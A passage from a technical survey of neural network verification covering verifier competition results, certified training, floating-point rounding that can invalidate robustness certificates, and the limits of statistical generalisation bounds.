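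The guarantee is much weaker if an attacker may change every pixel a little. Changing each of n coordinates by r produces a change of Euclidean length r√n, so a Euclidean radius of R guarantees robustness to such changes only up to R/√n per coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the maximum radius of 1.9 becomes about 8.8/255 per coordinate, slightly more than the usual radius of 8/255. For an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 coordinates, it becomes 1.25/255. The 71% ImageNet result at Euclidean radius 0.5 allows every pixel to change by only a third of one brightness step.

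Other kinds of noise don't solve this problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in 2020 that any noise which guarantees largest-coordinate radius r for every possible base classifier must have a standard deviation of at least a constant times r√n in 99% of the pixels. Kumar, Levine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year for a broad class of noise distributions. For Gaussian noise, we can calculate that certifying 8/255 on ImageNet with 100,000 unanimous copies would require σ to be at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The picture would be almost unrecognisable. The theorem of Blum and colleagues applies only when the guarantee must hold for every base classifier, so a method that used more information about a particular network could do better.

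### How much verifiers can settle

Developers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The organisers run all the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, most with a single graphics processor. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier settles it by proving the property or producing an input that violates it.

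Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven programs competed on 16 main sets of cases in the 2025 round. α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 cases. It won again in July 2026, against twelve other programs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases (94%) in 24 main sets, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

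| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
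| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on the choice of cases. Nearly a third of them come from the sentence classifiers, which have only 30 inputs. Without those cases, the figure falls to 91%. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets after removing cases that simple methods could prove, which makes those sets harder than a random sample. Participants vote on which sets count, and nobody chose the cases to represent networks in use.

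Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 cases for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but left more than a third of the cases undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. In some of the VGG-16 cases only one pixel may change, which probably keeps most neurons from switching between active and inactive. The transformers contain multiplications and exponentials as well as ReLUs, and every pixel may change by up to 1/255. Their designers had already cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the resulting models classify only about 60% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly.

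Time limits also affect the results. The limits for all the cases in a set should add up to at most six hours, which leaves 20 seconds for each sentence-classifier case, 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 case and eight minutes for each traffic sign. An undecided case might need a few more minutes or many years, and the results don't show which.

One set contains logical formulas written as networks, much like the 17-node network in the section on complexity. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and so as many as 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, yet four verifiers settled all 100 cases. The formulas are random and small, and modern methods for logical formulas solve most such cases quickly, so this result is consistent with NP-hardness.

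The competition also gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic program called SuperSimple, which searches for an attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It refuted 1,007 properties, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544, while the winner proved 1,982. Finding failures is therefore easier than proving properties. The comparison isn't exact, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

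The second-placed program, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. None of its answers in the main sets was wrong.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. In 2026, the organisers counted 955 wrong answers from a new program called Agate, whose developer traced them partly to a late bug in how Agate wrote out counterexamples. There were 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, two from SobolBox and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals combine counterexamples that didn't work with false claims of proof. A false claim of proof is much worse for safety, since anyone can test a counterexample by running the network.

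False proofs are also harder to find. The organisers can detect one only if another program produces a working counterexample or if they know the right answer in advance. On the vision transformer set, ACT reported all 200 properties as proved and received full marks, while the next best program managed 123. ACT may be right, but the set's designers had already removed the cases in which they could find an attack, so an incorrect proof would probably go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may not reveal such errors.

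To close this gap, the competition now includes cases with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples but gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The organisers want verifiers eventually to output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. For some robust networks, even the shortest proof would be very long.

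It isn't always clear whether an answer is wrong, because rounding makes some counterexamples work on one machine and fail on another. The organisers introduced a tolerance of one in a million for this reason, and in 2025 they scored the results both with it and with only exact counterexamples accepted. With the tolerance, 382 properties that SobolBox had reported as proved became errors. SobolBox isn't sound, because it bases such reports on samples and optimisation instead of a proof. But CORA also lost 18 proofs under the tolerance, NNV lost 19 and NeuralSAT lost 12.

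### Training for verifiability

Engineers can train networks that are easier to verify instead of improving the verifier. The network h from the first section, h(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁), shows why this can work. Interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of h within radius r of (0, 0), which is 1 − r, so it certifies every radius below 1, compared with only up to 0.375 for g.

Certified training pushes a network in this direction. It calculates a bound on the worst loss within the radius, usually with interval arithmetic, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Surprisingly, tighter relaxations often produce networks with lower certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues concluded in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022) that the loss from a tighter relaxation can jump, or react too strongly, when the weights change, which makes it hard to optimise. Recent methods mix the interval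 loss with the loss on attacked examples, because intervals alone restrict the network too much.

Kaulen trained six networks in this way for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues describe the networks as state of the art. The last column of the table shows the range in which each network's true robust accuracy lies.

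| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
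| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

At 8/255, the verifier settled almost every image, so even a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy to no more than 36.8%. Any further gain would have to come from a better network. The verifier matters much more at 2/255. The wide network may be more robust than the standard one, but its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower because the verifier leaves twice as many images undecided. In total, the verifier used about 35 days of computing time on images that timed out.

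Certified networks are currently much less accurate than the best networks without a proof. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified network classifies 57% of unchanged images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35%. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues, trained only to resist attacks, reached about 94% on unchanged images and 74% under attack. It is also much larger and learned from a great many computer-generated images, so certified training doesn't account for the whole difference. A stronger attack could lower the 74%, but no attack of this size can push the certified network's accuracy below 35%, at least if the verifier and its arithmetic are correct.

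### Spreading the work over several processors

Large networks also fill the memory of a graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that companies use to train large models. The first divides the weights and the calculation of the bounds between two processors. It cut the peak memory for a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, though, it has to use interval bounds for some neurons. This caused the huge errors in the six-layer digit classifier, where the bounds were still sound but too loose to be useful.

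The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single processor. For wide networks, this method reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% when the verifier used bound propagation alone.

The saving disappeared with branch and bound. The weights of the six-layer digit classifier take up only 1.5 megabytes, but α,β-CROWN also stores adjustable slopes for each neuron in each of the thousands of cases it handles at once, and these took up about 1.5 gigabytes. For a CIFAR-100 network with 95 megabytes of weights, the slopes needed more than 4 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore want to divide the slopes among processors next, which would let a verifier handle more cases at a time. But if the search has to follow every branch, doubling the number of processors allows only one more level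 of splitting.

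## Does a proof about the mathematical network hold for the program that runs?

Even after settling every branch, most verifiers have proved something only about a function of exact real numbers. The program that runs stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, a number has 53 significant binary digits, so beyond 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) the format skips some whole numbers. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 therefore rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1.

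A neuron adds up many products, so its value can depend on the order of the additions. Ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million orders, even if we count a + b and b + a as the same. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, so the order varies with the hardware, the software library and even the batch size (how many inputs the network processes at once). Two machines with identical weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same picture.

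### False certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can invalidate a certificate. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and checked them with a complete verifier, MIPVerify. They then adjusted the brightness of a picture until the verifier only just declared it robust. This made the smallest margin within the radius so tiny that rounding errors could exceed it. By trying tiny random changes, they then found pictures within the radius that the running program misclassified. They found such pictures for several of the convolution methods in PyTorch, a widely used software library, but had to search separately for each method because each rounds differently.

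These networks were ordinary and only the pictures were unusual, but in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network to exploit rounding. The verifier reported it as robust when it was not, and the same method could hide a backdoor. They found that a very small change to the weights stopped this attack, but expected that others would be possible.

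A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough to guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed program. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always enclose the exact output of the mathematical network, and practically sound if they always enclose the output of the deployed program. The program's output depends on the precision and order of operations in its environment, and in some programs the order of additions varies randomly between runs.

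The sum at the start of this section illustrates the difference. A verifier that calculates 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) with interval arithmetic gets an interval containing only 1, the correct result in exact arithmetic. If the deployed program calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶, it gets 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis and its variants, the usual ways of achieving theoretical soundness, do not guarantee practical soundness.

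They also built networks that detect the environment they run in and change their behaviour accordingly. This is possible because rounding differs between environments. (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format, but 1 in double precision. They tested several well-known verifiers, and all were vulnerable to such networks. Tests on the developer's machine could also miss the problem if the customer's machine did the arithmetic in a different order or precision. However, these networks were built to deceive, so the experiment shows that the verifiers' guarantee can fail, but not that it often fails for ordinary networks.

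### How large are the errors?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the gap for a certifier that compares a network's margin with a bound on its Lipschitz constant. The certifier uses exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. It also overestimates the network's sensitivity, which might have been enough to offset the rounding error.

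It was not, but Murray found false certificates for ordinary networks only at very small radii. The table gives these radii, measured in Euclidean distance, for three networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Format | Largest relative error of one rounding | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
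| Half precision (16 bits) | 0.0005 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

The usual certification radii for these networks are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. In single precision, even the smallest is about 70,000 times the largest radius in the table, but in half precision it is only about 16 times as large. One step on the 256-level brightness scale is about 130,000 times the largest error from rounding a pixel value near 1 in single precision, but only about 16 times the largest error in half precision.

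Murray also searched for false certificates at the usual radii, using unmodified test pictures and single precision, and found none. Most certified pictures pass by a margin far larger than the rounding error. The search could have missed some false certificates, but the result suggests that for ordinary networks of this kind, the difference between the mathematical network and the program rarely matters in single precision.

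Rounding errors can matter a great deal if someone else supplies the weights. Murray added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract its effect. With exact numbers, the two changes almost cancel, so the certificates hardly change. With rounding, the large intermediate values leave errors about a million times bigger than before. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures at radius 0.3. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates by finding a counterexample inside the radius. The same method refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. Test accuracy gives almost no warning of such a network, but checking the size of its intermediate values would reveal it.

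### Adding an error margin

One repair is to calculate how much rounding could change the output and require the certificate to hold with that much to spare. Each addition multiplies its exact result by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the largest relative error in the table. In a sum of n numbers, no number passes through more than n − 1 additions, whatever the order. The standard bound, which *TAO* (2025) derives for adding the numbers one after another, is therefore

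error ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

provided that (n − 1)u is below 1. For 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in double precision, the bound is about 4.4. An answer of 1 with a margin of 4.4 includes the other possible answer, 0, so the margin exposes the problem without knowing the order.

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the bound in single precision is about 0.02% of the sum of the absolute values. In half precision, (n − 1)u is about 1.5, so the bound doesn't apply. This failure is a weakness of the worst-case calculation, because real rounding errors partly cancel.

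Murray's certificate uses such bounds layer by layer. It requires

margin > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, ε is the radius, E₁ covers rounding at the original picture and E₂ covers rounding at every picture within the radius. Two separate terms are necessary because the program rounds each picture differently. The method also checks that no intermediate value becomes too large for the format. The next table shows the effect on certified accuracy in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and replaced part of the worst-case error with a measured one.

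| Images | Certified accuracy with exact arithmetic | With error margin | With margin and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |

Rounding errors grow with the size of the input. A CIFAR-10 photograph, treated as a vector, has a length about 200 times the radius in question, compared with about 35 times for a handwritten character. The size of the network doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10, because the network for handwritten characters has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point.

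Some other verifiers certify far fewer pictures once rounding is counted. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds on each neuron, certified 41.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly in exact arithmetic but only 3.0% after Murray included a deliberate underestimate of single-precision rounding error. DeepPoly adds an error for every product inside the network, and these errors build up through the layers. Double-precision rounding didn't reduce the number certified by either method, but in half precision neither certified any pictures.

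Most leading verifiers don't include such a margin. Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Murray's margin assumes that the machine follows the standard rounding rules, and some accelerator chips combine several operations in ways that the theory doesn't cover.

### Verifying one program, one order or whole numbers

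A second repair is to verify the program itself, including every rounding step. Rounding can change how even a single function behaves. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always rises with x. In single precision, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, the wrong one in 3% and none in the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

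The approach that models the program most faithfully is currently the least useful for whole networks. Its proofs would also apply only to the program as written, so they might not hold if a new library or processor changed the order of operations. However, Manino and colleagues found that the tools improved markedly after the release of an earlier version of their test set.

Fixing the order of operations makes verification much simpler. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if interval arithmetic performs the same operations as the program, in the same order and precision, its bounds also hold for the program. Tighter methods lose this guarantee because they rearrange formulas. CROWN, for instance, would simplify (x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ to x, whereas the program would round the first sum. A fixed order also makes the program slower, because libraries can no longer choose a faster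 order for each machine.

The order of addition doesn't matter with whole numbers, because computers add them exactly as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. Suppose the inputs and weights of a neuron are whole numbers between −127 and 127. A sum of 3,072 products is then at most about 50 million, while a 32-bit whole number can go up to about 2.1 billion. Jia and Rinard recommended networks that use whole numbers as one way to avoid the problem. These networks still have to round between layers to keep their numbers small, but they can do this identically on every machine.

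The drawback is that engineers have to verify the integer network, with all its rounding steps, rather than the original one. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the exact behaviour of such a network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. On cases that both could solve, their method was about ten times as fast as earlier methods that reason about individual bits.

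### Finitely many numbers, but far too many inputs

Every computer number format contains finitely many numbers, so an algorithm can decide whether a program has a property by trying every input. This is true even for sigmoid networks, whose verification over the real numbers depends on Tarski's open question. But at radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph has up to 17 possible levels, so there can be about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to try.

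In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved that no fast general method can avoid this search unless P equals NP. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input leads to a forbidden output. When linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and forbidden outputs, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for exact numbers. It is in NP because anyone can check a bad input by running the program on it. It is NP-hard because a network can still encode a logical formula. The encoding needs only simple numbers such as ½ and 1, which all practical formats store exactly, so rounding doesn't change it.

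The problem can become harder if the property concerns individual bits, such as "the last bit of the output is 0". Alsmann and colleagues separate two cases:

- If the network's weights are already in the format, the problem is still NP-complete.
- If the number of bits is a separate part of the question, the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

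The second case is harder because a short question can be about numbers with a million bits or more. For floating-point numbers, the problem is also PSPACE-complete if the exponent, which sets the position of the point, has a fixed number of bits. If the number of exponent bits isn't fixed, the problem is at least as hard as everything in PSPACE, and nobody knows exactly how hard. A computer has to line up the points of two floating-point numbers before adding them, and with unlimited exponents this can require an enormous shift.

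An earlier paper, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), had proved the PSPACE-hardness and presented quantised networks as harder to verify than exact ones. Alsmann and colleagues show that the difficulty rises only when bit-level properties are combined with a separately stated number of bits, so rounding alone isn't the cause. They conclude that sound tools for rounded networks are feasible without a fundamental increase in computation. This is reasonable for worst-case complexity, but two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. The 2020 paper reported that existing tools could handle much larger networks with exact arithmetic than with quantised arithmetic.

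### Robust networks in floating-point arithmetic

Robust networks can exist despite rounding. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network outputs exactly the function's rounded value at every input the format can represent. Interval arithmetic also gives the exact lowest and highest output of this network on every box of inputs. So if a robust classifier exists for a set of inputs, some floating-point network makes the same predictions on them, and interval arithmetic can prove that this network is robust at the same radius.

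Over the real numbers, interval arithmetic can't be exact even for some simple functions, because a network would have to match infinitely many values, whereas floating point has only finitely many. Because of rounding, the theorem holds even for networks without ReLU or any other activation function. In exact arithmetic these networks could compute only affine maps, but rounding makes the maps slightly nonlinear, and enough layers can build any function from these small nonlinearities.

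The theorem assumes that a robust classifier exists and doesn't provide a way to train the network. The network can also be too large to build. Single precision has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, so a two-class function of one input can be an arbitrary list of 2.1 billion answers. Storing the list takes about 67 million 32-bit weights for one input and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for two. Useful functions are far more regular than an arbitrary list, but the theorem doesn't show how much smaller their networks could be.

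The theorem also specifies that every sum is computed from left to right. The network in the proof depends on exactly how each sum is rounded, so a machine that adds in another order could compute a different function, and the proof of robustness would no longer apply.

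## What can test data show about inputs not yet seen?

Certificates cover only the regions around particular inputs, so engineers rely on samples to predict how a network will perform on new inputs. Statistical theory shows that there are limits to what engineers can infer from a sample, even when future inputs come from the same distribution.

### What a test set establishes

Suppose a tester draws N inputs independently from the distribution of future inputs, and nobody has used them to train or choose the network. The true error is the share of all future inputs that the network would misclassify. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured error differs from the true error by no more than

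√(ln 40 / 2N).

For N = 10,000 this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The formula doesn't contain the number of weights or input dimensions, so 10,000 test inputs are as informative about a network with a billion weights as about the two-input network g.

Test data can also be used to estimate certified accuracy on new images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 test images. If those images are a fair sample, its certified accuracy on all future images of the same kind is very likely between 64.6% and 67.4%. This estimate covers only the percentage of new images that would have certificates. To find out whether a particular new image has one, someone has to run the verifier on it.

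Using the same test set many times weakens the guarantee, but only slowly. If engineers compare 1,000 networks on it and keep the best, the bound has to hold for all 1,000 at once. This replaces ln 40 with ln 40,000 and widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when errors are rare. An exact upper bound is the highest error rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no more errors than we observed. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses this method in its own bounds. A network with failure rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/N. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%.

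### Failure rates too low to measure

Aircraft engineers often require a system to fail less than once in a billion hours if its failure would be catastrophic. By the 3/N rule, showing this by testing alone takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined the possible shortcut of running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each for 100,000 hours is feasible. But the calculation depends on independence, and to confirm it at this level, testers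 would have to measure how often both programs fail together, which again takes billions of hours.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would need to record nearly 100 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

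The 3/N rule treats the system as a black box. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, so the rule doesn't limit it, but the proof guarantees only the property it establishes, and only for the inputs it covers.

### How large a sample do hidden failures require?

In the last part of their 2023 theorem, Bastounis and colleagues described a network that is robust on most of its data but has k weak points among the 2ⁿ corners of a cube. With n = 20 and k = 1,000, each new input has a probability of 1,000/2²¹, or about 0.00048, of being a weak point. The chance that a sample contains no weak points is 62% for 1,000 inputs and 5% for 6,300.

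Bastounis and colleagues conclude that engineers need to certify a model on datasets that are exponentially large in n to minimise the risks. This is true if the aim is to find every weak point. If there is only one, a tester needs about 3 × 2ⁿ⁺¹ inputs for a 95% chance of finding it. That is 6.3 million inputs for n = 20 and more than 10⁹²⁵ for n = 3,072.

But no user will meet by chance a failure that takes 10⁹²⁵ samples to find. A tester who only needs to show that the failure rate is below some figure p needs about 3/p inputs, whatever n is, so the exponential requirement doesn't apply. The necessary sample also doesn't grow with n if weak points make up a fixed share of the corners. The exponential requirement matters more when an attacker chooses the inputs, because one weak point is enough if the attacker can find it.

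### Guarantees from training data

Labelled examples kept for testing can't be used for training, and a test result doesn't explain why a network generalises. Theorists have therefore tried to derive guarantees from the training data. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the training error, because the network was fitted to those data. For example, a network that has memorised its training examples has no training error, whatever its true error.

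The simplest repair is a bound that holds for every network at once but is weaker for complicated ones. Suppose a program can compress the network to C bits by a method fixed in advance. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use a standard bound of this kind. With m training examples and 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

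√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln 20) / 2m).

With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of 8.4 percentage points, while an uncompressed network with a million 32-bit weights has a margin of about 1,500 points. The second bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than guessing would achieve.

One way to tighten such bounds is to consider only the networks that training produces, which might, for example, have small weights or weights close to their initial values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some well-known bounds of this type get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. According to their fitted curves, 16 times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of 3.3 but increased the bounds by a factor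 of 6.6. This problem was less severe when each update used more examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that generalisation bounds for deep networks fail because they rely on uniform convergence, the requirement that a typical sample give a good estimate of the true error for every network in the class at once. Their example uses points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, each point labelled by its sphere. A network with 100,000 hidden neurons learned to separate them, and its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point straight to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network still gave the original labels, so it misclassified all of the moved points. An adversarial perturbation does the reverse, changing the network's answer while the right answer stays the same.

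The moved points are spread evenly over the spheres, just like the original ones, so taken by themselves they are an equally typical sample. A uniform bound therefore can't exclude them as unusual. The network's measured error on them is 100%, although its true error is tiny, so any uniform bound has to allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the two. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the same for a linear classifier, even when the bound covers only classifiers that training produces and that all have a tiny true error.

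Their result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the measured error can fall from the true error in either direction. It also does not settle whether uniform convergence works when engineers explicitly penalise large weights. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that later work recovered uniform convergence in similar examples, but only for a substitute model or under narrower conditions.

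### Why no measure is tight for every task

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every method that estimates a network's true error from only the network and its training data. The limit depends on the VC dimension d of the class of networks, which is the largest number of inputs for which every possible labelling is matched by some network in the class. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, any such estimate is wrong by at least about 1/8 in roughly half of the cases they consider.

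The figure of 1/8 comes from comparing two training methods on d randomly labelled inputs, half of which are in the training set. The first method happens to favour the network that labels every input correctly, so its true error is zero. The second picks at random among all the networks that fit the training data, so it is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, or a quarter of all d inputs. Someone who sees only the network and the training data can't tell which method produced it. An estimate of 1/8 is wrong by about 1/8 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

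Knowing the training method helps in estimating a model's error, but Gastpar and colleagues prove that no estimate can be tight on every task if the method learns some tasks well from too little data to learn all of them. In one example with 11 classes, the true error is always either 0 or 10/11. No estimate based on the method and the training data is guaranteed to come within 0.45 of the true error with a probability above about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss between the two values.

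The theorem doesn't exclude tight bounds for particular kinds of data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state which distributions their bounds cover. The theorem also doesn't apply to test data, where the 1.4-point margin for 10,000 inputs holds for every training method and distribution.

### Bounds that are better than guessing

To bound the error of an image classifier, Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler network whose error can be tightly bounded, and count how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled pictures that neither has trained on. If the simple network is wrong on at most 2% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 1.5%, the original network is wrong on at most 3.5%.

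With 99% confidence, the best bounds on the error are 1.79% for an MNIST network with a test error of 0.50%, and 17.36% for a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84%. A bound based on the size of the weights was about 4 × 10²¹% for the same CIFAR-10 network. However, the best bounds came from simple networks trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so they too depend on testing. The method is useful mainly where labels are expensive. For CIFAR-10 it used roughly 10,000 unlabelled pictures. Testing the network on the same number of labelled pictures would have given a bound of about 6.5%.

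Than and Phan (2025) make a bolder claim for large networks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, but it fails a simple check. They divide the space of inputs into 200 regions and count the training images in each. They report error bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, such as 30.0% for a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%. Their formula adds the same 26.5 points to every network's training error, because the added amount depends only on the counts.

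Suppose every ImageNet picture had a random label from the 1,000 classes. Any network would then have a true error of 99.9%. But a large enough network could memorise the training labels, and the formula would put its true error at no more than 26.5%. Than and Phan's theorem explicitly allows the network to depend on the training data, so this example contradicts it.

For language models, the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A loss of b bits is what an even guess among 2ᵇ tokens would give. Language models have far more weights than there are documents in their training data, so Lotfi and colleagues use tokens rather than documents as the data points. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 billion bits, or about one bit for every nine of the 1.2 trillion tokens in their dataset. They obtained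 non-vacuous bounds for compressed models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives tighter bounds using this method. The bounds improve as models grow, if the training data grow in proportion, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights adds less error. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives bounds for two smaller models. The table compares the results in bits per token. The first row is Finzi and colleagues' illustrative calculation with typical values.

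| Model | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large model | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |

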